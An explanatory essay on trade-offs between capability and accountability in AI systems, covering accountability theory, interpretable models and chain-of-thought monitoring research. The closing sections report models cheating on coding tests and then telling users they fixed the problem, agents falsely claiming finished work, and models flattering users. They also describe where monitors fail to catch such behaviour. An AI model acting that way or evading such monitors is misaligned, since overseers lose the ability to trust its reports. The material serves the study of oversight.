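# Capability and accountability in the design of AI systems

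## What capability and accountability mean, and when they compete

Capability is what an AI system can get done. Accountability is a relation between people in which someone must explain the system's actions to a body that can judge the explanation and impose consequences. The two aims can compete for engineering time. A team with a month to spend could make the system do more, or it could build the records, approval steps and stop controls that let somebody answer for what the system already does. Some work serves both aims.

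Capability has three parts: how hard the tasks are, how reliably the system does them, and how long it can work alone. A system can easily be strong in one and weak in another. It may solve very hard problems but only half the time, or do simple work all day without a mistake. Working alone matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools (such as a web browser or a payment system) over several steps towards a goal. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to read claims, check them against the policy, and pay or refuse them. The agent becomes more capable if it can handle a disputed house fire as well as a broken window, if it gets fewer claims wrong, or if it can run through a weekend with no clerk on duty.

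### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned. Subjects then accounted to the sovereign, but people now mostly use the word for what authorities owe to citizens. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to determine whether a given European agency was accountable. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

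In the insurance case, the insurer is the actor. Its forums include the customer whose claim the agent refused, an ombudsman, and a court. The insurer must first tell the forum what happened and why. The forum must then be able to question the account, and may then approve or condemn the insurer's conduct. A forum need not be the actor's employer or principal. A court, for example, can judge the insurer without having hired it. The obligation need not be legal either, since Bovens also counts informal duties and duties that an organisation takes on itself, such as a voluntary audit.

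Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates answering to someone from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone yet often secure redress, and because forums sometimes reward the actors they judge. A consequence may be a fine, a ruined reputation, or a veto of the decision.

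The definition also excludes transparency and consultation, which are often called accountability. An insurer that published its agent's source code would be transparent, but it would not yet owe any particular body an answer. An insurer that consulted its customers before switching the agent on would have taken advice, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. The prospect of having to answer later does, however, also affect what people do beforehand.

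Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, does not think this definition is an advance. He complains that talk of actors and forums restates a classic understanding in new words, that it blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power, and that it misleads when "sanction" comes to mean only punishment. Bovens's own wording seems to avoid the last problem, since it allows for rewards. The complaint about novelty may be fair, but it matters little to an engineer, who can use the definition as a list of conditions to check against a real system. The older, vaguer uses of the word do not provide such a list.

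Those uses cause confusion in debates about AI. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, finds that some writers treat accountability as nearly the same as being morally justifiable, while others mean only that someone can trace a system's performance or check it against existing law. He separates three senses and takes the names of two of them from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability concerns who caused a bad event and deserves blame for it. Agent accountability is what people owe those who delegated power to them, as an employee does to an employer or an official does to the public. ("Agent" here means a delegate, not a piece of software.) Accountability as a virtue is a disposition to welcome scrutiny and own up to failures.

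People who use "accountability" in different senses can reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which accounts closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders are thinking of agent accountability, while its critics mean the forensic kind. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, also finds that people from different disciplines bring "fundamentally different and even incompatible ideas" to the term. Bovens's relation is the useful sense for questions of design, and the word has that sense from here on. Accountability in this sense does not guarantee good conduct, since, as Lechterman points out, an official who faithfully carries out the orders of a genocidal regime is in many respects perfectly accountable.

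### Why the actor is a person or an organisation

Bovens allows individuals and organisations as actors. Software now makes decisions that a clerk or a doctor used to make, but there are reasons not to count it as an actor too. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who writes on ethics and computing, compared blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, apply the comparison to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They hold that a model may in some sense "choose" to refuse a loan, but that the choice lacks the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. They also dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from developers, owners and operators. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues add in *No One to Blame* (2026) that nobody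 can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse.

Lechterman reports the opposing view of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an artificial system cannot be responsible for wrongdoing but can still be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This stretches the accountability relation rather far. Deleting the insurer's agent is a sensible repair because it may well prevent the next wrong refusal, but the insurer bears the loss, and the customer still needs someone who can give reasons, reopen the claim and pay. The actor is therefore the developer (the organisation that builds a model), the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use), or particular people inside either.

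### Four barriers and a gap

Saying that some person or organisation must be accountable does not ensure that one will be. Nissenbaum's 1996 essay named four barriers to accountability, and Cooper and colleagues restate each of them for systems that learn from data.

One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is at fault for a harm. For example, a lender may adapt a model that another company trained on a third company's data, and the adapted model may turn away good applicants. Kroll gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a software subroutine crashed and set off a chain of failures that made the rocket self-destruct, with direct losses of about $370 million. The inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements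 engineers, test engineers and project managers, and no single person or team bore it directly. Kroll adds that this was avoidable, because an organisation can make its leaders explicitly answerable for the whole.

"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when developers treat errors as a fact of nature. If a model for detecting skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time, the developer can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected errors. A similar excuse is to blame the computer. The developer says the model is performing within its guaranteed error rate, as though the rate were a property of the machine and nobody had decided that it was good enough. Cooper and colleagues observe that a developer can switch between the two excuses, calling a single error a bug and then, when pressed, defending the model as a whole.

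The last barrier is ownership without liability. For instance, a software vendor cites trade secrets to keep out independent auditors but disclaims responsibility for harm in its terms of service.

Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to how companies produce software and institutions adopt it, not to the nature of software. They consider tracing harm through borrowed components a technical challenge that can be addressed. Their best evidence that barriers can weaken comes from research on fairness, where many computer scientists worked to correct discriminatory outputs rather than dismiss them as bugs or as an inherent property of machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues are less hopeful, and argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions cannot be accountable, however hard anyone tries.

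Another worry concerns machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. The manual for an ordinary machine states what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This arrangement breaks down when a machine learns, because it changes its own behaviour in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator ordered it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be held responsible, and he calls such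 cases the responsibility gap.

He ties the gap directly to capability. The lift is useful because it learns while it works, but it learns by trial and error, so it must sometimes make mistakes. If he is right, at least some gains in capability remove control, and therefore also remove the basis for responsibility.

*The responsibility gap* has critics. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily produce such a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem where there is one. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warning of its dangers. His subject is also responsibility, and for most of the paper he does not separate moral from legal responsibility. Accountability in Bovens's sense, by contrast, can survive a loss of control, because a society can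 decide in advance who will answer. Nissenbaum, as Lechterman reads her, held that a person may have to account for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has done without being to blame for it. The lift example therefore shows that there may be no one to blame, but whether anyone has a duty to explain the half-hour and pay for it depends on law, contract and the records the manufacturer kept.

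### What the relation needs from a design

Lechterman names two conditions for accountability. The parties must agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard, and the party that owes the account must be able to give it. Agreement on these terms comes mostly from outside engineering, but the ability to give an account depends heavily on how the system is engineered. For example, even a well-intentioned insurer cannot explain a refusal if its system kept no record of the decision.

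For Bovens's relation to work, then, four things must hold of an AI system:

- Someone can explain its behaviour, or the forum has nothing to question.
- Someone can stop it. A forum's power to block a decision is worth little if the payment has already gone out, and a person who could never have intervened has, on Matthias's principle, a good excuse.
- Someone can trace its actions back to the model, the instructions and the people behind them. Kroll insists on this link: unless the account shows that the party answering either caused the outcome or was culpable for it, a forum will struggle to hold that party accountable.
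- Someone has a duty to answer, and cannot pass it down the line.

Records are more necessary for AI than for much other engineering. Kroll describes two ways to make sure that a machine does what it should. Engineers can set a rule in advance and verify that the machine meets it, as they do for the load on a bridge, or they can keep records so that someone can review the machine's conduct afterwards. The first method is powerful when people can write the rule down. But organisations tend to use AI where people cannot do so, and leave the details of the rule to the system. They then have to rely more on later review.

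None of the four requirements can substitute for another. Complete logs do not help a customer if no one has to respond to the customer. Naming a manager who can neither explain nor stop the system hardly helps more, and the manager may be there only to take the blame. Kroll notes that accounts of accidents with autonomous systems often cite "human error" even where the human had little meaningful control.

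### The frontier and the tax

To meet each accountability requirement, a team may have to give up some performance, time or money. This loss is usually called a tax. An example with invented figures shows when there is a tax. Suppose the insurer can choose from four designs that all cost the same to run.

| Design | How it works | Capability: claims settled correctly within a day, per 100 given to the agent | Accountability: disputed decisions the insurer can explain and trace to a named person, per 100 |
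|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent decides alone and keeps only the outcome | 90 | 20 |
| B | The agent records every step; a clerk approves large claims | 80 | 70 |
| C | The agent records every step; a clerk approves every claim and signs the reasons | 60 | 90 |
| D | The agent keeps partial logs; a clerk approves every claim without reading it | 65 | 40 |

A design is on the frontier if no available design is at least as good on both aims and better on one. A, B and C are all on it. The two aims compete among these designs, because the insurer cannot move from one to another without losing some capability or some accountability. How much capability it gives up for each point of accountability depends on how accountable the system already is. Going from A to B loses 10 points of capability and gains 50 of accountability, or a fifth of a point lost for each point gained. Going from B to C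 loses 20 points and gains 20, which is five times as much capability lost for each point gained.

Matthias's paper describes a real case in which capability and accountability compete sharply. A program identifies lung-cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would defeat most of the program's purpose because, as Matthias says, nobody would need the machine if an expert were at hand. Requiring the clinic to keep the images and the program's outputs would presumably limit its usefulness far less. Capability therefore competes here with expert approval in particular, and record-keeping may provide some of the same accountability.

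Design B beats design D on both aims, by 15 points on one and 30 on the other, so an insurer that has D can improve both at once by switching to B. This room for improvement is called slack. The switch still takes the month of work, but it doesn't reduce performance. Slack is easy to miss because people compare the systems they happen to have. An insurer that knew only C and D would see that D settles five more claims in every hundred and explains far fewer decisions. It might well conclude that accountability was the reason C settled fewer claims, when the fault lies in the clerk who approves without reading and in logs that nobody can use.

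The aims are complements when more of one permits more of the other. The table shows what each design can do with the claims it receives, but the insurer also decides how many claims to give it. Suppose the insurer's lawyers let A handle only the 30 smallest of every 100 incoming claims, because they could not defend its larger decisions in court. They let B handle 90. If the success rates hold, A settles 27 of the 100 claims and B settles 72. B is less capable than A but settles more claims because people can answer for its decisions. If the lawyers let C handle all 100 claims, it settles 60, which is fewer than B, so the aims compete again.

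Work on capability can also support accountability. Reliability is a part of capability, and Cooper and colleagues argue that work on robustness (whether a model behaves as expected under unusual or hostile conditions) also bears on accountability. Researchers who study robustness must state exactly what they expect of the model, and a forum can then use that statement to tell a failure from normal operation.

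A table like this one can mislead. Cooper and colleagues say modellers wrongly assume that a trade-off is the correct way to model fairness and accuracy. One could make the same mistake with capability and accountability by drawing a frontier before looking for designs. The single accountability score also leaves out whether anyone can stop the agent, and it depends on who is holding the system to account. Lechterman notes that a system may be perfectly accountable in one relation and dramatically unaccountable in another. Design B may score 70 for the insurer's own auditors but close to zero for a customer who has no right to see the records.

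## What it costs to build models whose workings can be read

People can explain a model's decision most directly when they can read how the model reached it. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal workings produce its output. Many researchers have assumed that making a model more interpretable makes it less accurate. In recent tests on tabular data, interpretable models lost little accuracy but could take longer to train. Interpretable language models need hundreds of times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and those built so far are small.

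### Predicting from tables of data

A bank's loan records form a table, with a row for each borrower and a column for each fact, such as income, debts and years in work. A model learns from past rows to predict, for instance, whether a new applicant will repay. People can read some of these models. A linear model multiplies each fact by a fixed number and adds the results, and a small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Other models, such as large neural networks, are called black boxes because they combine the facts in so many ways that nobody can follow the calculation, even with every number in view.

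Statisticians were already discussing a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in the 1990s, as Fazelpour notes in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), and a chart of it from DARPA, the US military's research agency, later circulated widely. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. An explanation constructed afterwards only approximates the black box, so it may not match how the model made the decision, whereas a readable model is its own explanation. Rudin also denied that readable models must predict worse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing dispute between those who expect accuracy to fall as explainability rises and those who consider this uncommon in practice.

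Requiring a model to be interpretable can reduce accuracy on some datasets and not on others, so both sides can be right. Fazelpour considers the set H of all the models that a team could train for a task. Let L(h) be the error of a model h on the data, and let h* be the model with the least error. The accurate models are those for which L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε, where ε is a margin too small to matter. Requiring interpretability limits the team to a subset C of H. This never improves measured accuracy, because the best model in C also belongs to H. But it increases the error by more than ε only when C contains none of the accurate models. Many quite different models are often about equally accurate, and an interpretable one may be among them, but the team has to test whether one is.

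In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test of readable models, covering 16 methods and 216 real datasets. They used nine methods to predict a number on 137 datasets, and seven to predict a yes or no on the other 79. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) won most consistently. An EBM learns a separate curve for each column of data, and sometimes for a pair of columns, then adds up the curves' values for the case at hand. A bank could print the curve for debt and see how much each extra thousand pounds counts against an applicant.

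EBMs ranked first when the task was to predict a number. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was in the group behind them, but its scores did not differ significantly from theirs. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. EBMs and symbolic regression also stayed near the top when the researchers tested them on a range of outcomes left out of the training data.

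For yes-or-no predictions, EBMs had only a slight lead, and the results of most other methods overlapped too much to rank them. The researchers tried to predict which method would win from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how evenly it divides between yes and no. This worked when the outcome was a number but mostly failed when it was yes or no. A lender that wants a readable model for predicting default therefore has to train several and compare them.

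Billa and colleagues use the phrase "interpretability tax" for training time. One of their methods, which searches for the smallest decision tree that still predicts well, took about a hundred times as long as the standard way of growing a tree. Its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate. EBMs and other flexible methods took ten to a hundred times as long as simple ones. The absolute times were still short, because the researchers allowed each final training run at most 300 seconds on one processor core, though the search for good settings could add up to 100 minutes. A lender spends this time when it trains the model, not when it judges an application. Training would take longer on very large tables, where Billa and colleagues consider symbolic regression impractical.

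The researchers judged how readable the models were by counting the terms in a formula or the nodes in a tree, and did not check whether people could follow them. These counts allow comparisons only between models of the same kind. The comparison also included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy a readable model gives up. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but that study mainly covered models that add up curves.

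In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) directly compare black boxes with readable models, although their main subject is how to grade explanations. They trained four kinds of black box, including neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees), as well as a linear model and an additive model, which sums one smooth curve per column of data. They scored yes-or-no predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"). For loan defaults, AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

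| Predictor | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 | 83 |
| Additive model, one curve per column | 0.900 | 100 |
| Curves built from the best explanation of the black boxes | 0.895 | 105 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 117 |

The additive model put 900 of every 1,000 pairs in the right order, and the black boxes put about 17 more in the right order. The gain is small, but it removes about a sixth of the additive model's mistakes, which a large lender might find worth having. The number of loan decisions that would change can't be calculated from AUC alone, because it also depends on where the lender sets its cut-off.

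The gap for a particular lender could be wider or narrower. Only eight of the study's 13 real datasets have yes-or-no outcomes, so their average gap is a poor guide to the gap on another dataset. The lender's gap could be wider because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, and a lender would pick the best of them for its own data. It could be narrower because the additive model used one column at a time, whereas an EBM can also use pairs.

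Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between columns, which is why pairs of columns matter. For example, a large debt may be harmless for an applicant with a high income but ruinous for one without. A black box can represent this interaction, but a model that adds up a separate curve for each column cannot.

Their results also support Rudin's complaint about explanations. Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation of a black box into a set of curves, added the curves up, and checked how well the sum reproduced the black box's output on new cases. The best explanation method, SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the columns, reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in that output. Its summed curves predicted the real outcome slightly less well than the additive model did. A bank that explains a black box through such curves keeps the 17 extra pairs,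 but its explanation leaves out the interactions that produced them, whereas the additive model's curves are the whole calculation.

### Training a language model that people can read

A language model takes in text rather than a table, so it has no columns whose effects could be drawn as curves. The text passes through a network. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, designers specify how the network learns but not what it learns. They find that methods for understanding such networks have lagged behind what the networks can do. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

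In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this spreading while training small transformers. Transformers are the standard design for language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and each place in the list is a channel. Every layer reads from the channels, does a calculation, and writes the result back. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the neurons in the other layers work on one token at a time. Weights are the numbers that determine how strongly a channel affects a neuron, or a neuron a channel. In an ordinary model, called dense, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to almost every channel.

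A weight-sparse model has very few nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

1. They began with a dense network and trained it to predict the next token in Python code. The pretraining loss measures its error, and falls as the model gives more probability to the token that really comes next.
2. After each update, they kept the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough.
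3. They gradually reduced the share of weights that they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

When each neuron in a network can read from and write to only a few channels, the network is less able to spread one concept across many places.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that does a given job. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They gave every node in the network an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value, so it carries no information about the current text. An automatic search then looked for the fewest nodes that could still do the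 task to a set standard.

The surviving nodes and the nonzero weights, or edges, between them are the circuit for that task. The researchers measured interpretability by the number of edges, averaged over the 20 tasks, because a circuit with fewer edges leaves less to read. They also ran the opposite check, switching off only the circuit, and performance on the task fell severely.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention component uses the first signal to locate the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model uses it. A person can check every step, but reading each circuit took the researchers about a day, and they chose the three they read because they seemed simple.

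Another of these circuits revealed a fault in how the model closes lists. The model must use one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text grows, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A developer who had read this circuit could not excuse the failure as unforeseeable.

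### Capability, readability and computing cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits for simple behaviours were roughly 16 times smaller, so sparse training makes these behaviours much easier to read at equal capability.

The researchers also mapped the frontier between capability, measured by pretraining loss, and interpretability, measured by circuit size. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A developer can therefore trade one aim against the other by choosing how many weights can be nonzero. Widening the network moved the whole frontier outward, and doing so with the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability. In that case, the wider network has more places to put each connection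 and fewer connections per neuron.

This approach seems to avoid the trade-off only by using more computing. The insurer's designs in the earlier example all cost the same to run, but these models do not. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as a dense model of comparable capability. If costs rise in proportion to computing, the sparse equivalent of a dense model that cost $10,000 to train would cost between $1 million and $10 million, and every answer would cost more by a similar factor. For tables of data, the extra computing amounted to minutes of training.

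Better engineering could make sparse models more efficient. For instance, the current training method leaves many neurons inactive, and software could make better use of the zeros. Even so, Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way, but they hope for readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers could study these to learn which patterns to look for in larger models.

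More computing might not be enough to make capable models readable. On the harder tasks, many nodes still served several purposes. A capable model may also do complex things in ways that have no simple description, and its circuits would then be enormous even if every edge were clear. The researchers also acknowledge that the number of edges is only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit.

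Researchers have also tried a use of sparse models that takes less computing power. They trained a sparse model to match an existing dense model layer by layer, with a translator between the two at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for "single or double quotation mark" and translated the change back. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark, which suggests that the sparse model had captured a signal the dense model uses. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both trials used four-layer models, so the method is still far from ready for the models that companies sell. For those, people still depend on partial evidence from inside the network and on other evidence, such as the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

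In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined the surviving weights one at a time. They removed each weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a separate language model to write a short rule for where the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. They also rejected rules that covered more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing.

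In the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably. The fairest comparison is between two models that Drori trained on simple stories in 2026, which had the same architecture but different sparsity. In the sparse model, 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed, against 1.5 per cent in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4 per cent passed.

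Sparse training therefore makes individual weights several times more likely to have a plain description, which independently supports the claim that it helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack one. The weights that affect the output most do somewhat better, with about a quarter passing in the sparse models. But a rule for when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does. Drori's work may also bear on the cost. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that his sparse model has a dense final stage, and that this mixture recovers more of the frontier than full sparsity does.

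### What a less accurate model means for a loan applicant

Fazelpour argues that a trade-off between two measurements of a model is a trade-off between two values only if the measurements track the values. Many writers assume that they do. If a lender's best readable model scored lower than its best black box, these writers would conclude that the lender must choose between accurate decisions and accountable ones. On how to make that choice, Fazelpour cites Babic and colleagues, who would accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of a fair procedure when an institution allocates scarce resources, and London, who argues that accuracy and reliability matter more than explanation in medicine.

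Measured accuracy may not match the accuracy people care about. Fazelpour distinguishes the outcome that matters to an institution from the proxy it can measure. For example, a hospital may want to find patients with severe needs, but people disagree about what counts as "severe needs", so the hospital trains its model on something simpler. If the proxy is poor, a model that predicts it more accurately can still lead to worse decisions. A lender has a similar problem because it only sees whether people repay if it lends to them.

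People mostly want interpretability as a means to safety, trust, fair procedure or public accountability, which a readable model may or may not provide. Fazelpour concludes that giving up some measured accuracy can sometimes both improve decisions and advance these goals.

In a hypothetical example, two models each judge the same 1,000 loan applications. Before anyone complains, the black box gets 80 wrong and the readable model gets 95 wrong. Some of these mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. The readable model's printout shows one such applicant that she lost most of her points for a debt she cleared last year, and the lender has to correct its records and reconsider. If 30 applicants get wrong refusals reversed this way, 65 wrong decisions remain. Applicants refused by the black box get only a general reason. If five of them still find the error that counted against them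 and get their refusals reversed, 75 wrong decisions remain. The lender using the readable model ends up with fewer wrong decisions even though its model was less accurate, and its applicants can hold it to account.

This result depends on how many mistakes the appeals correct. After subtracting any appeals granted to people who then default, they must correct more than 15 extra refusals to make up for the readable model's lower accuracy. If few files contain errors, or few applicants appeal, the black box remains more accurate and the lender still has to trade accuracy against readability.

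Now suppose the applicant cannot contest the refusal, because the lender keeps the printout to itself and nobody has a duty to reopen the case. The readable model still makes 15 more wrong decisions, and the applicant gains nothing from it, though the lender's own auditors might. The models and their scores are the same as before, but giving up measured accuracy no longer helps the lender with both aims, because it now leads to worse decisions without making the lender any more accountable to the applicant. Fazelpour's argument holds here, since the lender cannot tell from the scores alone which model to use.

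There may also be a cheaper way to let people contest a refusal than building a readable model. A lender with a black box could show each applicant the facts it gave the model, correct any mistakes, and run the application again. This requires good records and a duty to respond. It works well for an applicant who says a fact is wrong, but less well for one who thinks the model treats a true fact unfairly, such as a career break to look after a child. The lender could run her application again without the break, but this would show only the break's effect in combination with her other circumstances. With an additive model, she or a court could see how much a break of that length lowers every applicant's score.

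## What it costs to keep a model's written reasoning readable

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought lets people investigate why a system did something even when nobody can interpret the underlying network. The record is incomplete, but it usually reveals more than the system's actions do. Developers can make it more informative by letting a model reason for longer, which takes more computing and time but has so far reduced capability only a little. This tradeoff may be getting worse, because the newest models can do more without writing anything down.

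### Why written reasoning counts as evidence

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it has to work through a hard problem in stages, and the text it has already written carries results from one stage to the next. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever led to high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect this process to produce informative text. First, training selects reasoning that helps the model reach its answer. Second, nobody penalises the model for what its reasoning contains, so it has no incentive to leave out a plan to cheat.

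A model's written reasoning can reveal that it is considering cheating, but doesn't always. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind OpenAI's summary, describes a model given a coding task that it could not complete honestly. In one run, the model considered tampering with how the program measured time and wrote that this was arguably cheating. In another, it cheated without showing any sign of it in its reasoning, then told the user that it had made the fix.

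Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, note that written reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer, or justify a decision after the fact. Omissions are possible because the chain of thought is one of the network's outputs, and much of the calculation is never written down. An insurer's AI agent, for instance, might refuse a claim because of the claimant's postcode but write two paragraphs about an exclusion in the policy.

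A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the model's real calculation. OpenAI's researchers aim for something weaker, monitorability, which is how well a reader of a model's reasoning and actions can predict a given property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The reader, or monitor, is usually a second language model. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain the difference with a long multiplication. A model may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. The text is then an incomplete record, but any reader who knows that step can still follow it. Conversely, even perfectly faithful reasoning is useless to a monitor if it is written in French and the monitor cannot read French.

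The weaker standard suits some of a forum's questions better than others. A partial record may be enough for an auditor to predict correctly whether an agent cheated. But a customer who asks why the insurer refused her claim needs the actual reasons, and a text that leaves one out could mislead her even if the auditor found it useful.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

To grade a monitor, researchers have to know what the agent did, or why, without relying on the reasoning itself. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments between them, that establish this in different ways:

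- Intervention evaluations run the same task with and without one change. In a set of medical cases, for example, the change is to add the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. If the model's answers shift, the guess must have caused the shift, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the reasoning.
- Process evaluations use problems that have only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly taken one of them, and the monitor looks for it.
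- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks whose result gives the conduct away. If a coding task is impossible and the program still passes its tests, the model must have subverted the tests. The monitor has to say whether it did.

The researchers score monitors by a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it clears. If an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that flags 80 of those 100 and clears 810 of the other 900 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin would score 0.25, and flagging every run would score 0.

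The score stays the same if cheating becomes rarer, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. If a later model cheats in only 10 runs and the monitor is as good as before, the monitor flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 honest runs, and the score is still 0.72. But only 8 of these 107 flags are right, compared with 80 of the 170 flags for the first model. A high g-mean² therefore doesn't guarantee that a forum could act on a flag without checking it.

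Interventions need an adjusted TPR formula because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a four-option multiple-choice question. Without a hint, the model guesses and picks a given option 25 per cent of the time. With a hint pointing to that option, it follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the option 85 per cent of the time. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it must have caused at least 60/85, or 71 per cent, of the answers that match it. A monitor that flags at least this share of those answers gets the maximum score for TPR.

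This is a lenient standard. In the example, the hint caused 80/85 of the hinted answers, or 94 per cent, so a monitor could get a perfect score while missing a quarter of them. The two shares converge when the model rarely gives the hinted answer unprompted, and the researchers recommend designing tasks that way. The process evaluations are also lenient, because they have no clear innocent cases and the researchers therefore set TNR to 1.

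### Reading the reasoning and reading the actions

Guan and colleagues tested monitors on the same runs, giving some only the chain of thought, some only the actions and final answers, and some everything. Monitors given only the reasoning did significantly better than those given only the actions, at every level of reasoning effort. Those given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. With only actions or very short reasoning, monitors did poorly enough that the researchers doubt anyone could rely on them.

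The advantage was not universal. In one group of tasks, the tools were broken or essential information was missing, and the agent misbehaved by claiming to have done the work. Such a lie takes no planning, and some of the agents' reasoning contained no trace of it. An insurer would have the same difficulty with an agent that falsely claimed to have checked a police report, and a log of the files the agent opened would be better evidence. Monitors were also very bad at detecting when a model sided with a user in a moral dispute to please the user. The comparison between companies is less certain than the other findings, because all the monitors were OpenAI models and may have been better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

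### A smaller model that reasons for longer

Most developers let the deployer choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Deployers can use this setting to make their systems easier to monitor. A small model on high effort can be as capable as a large model on low effort, and it leaves more reasoning to read.

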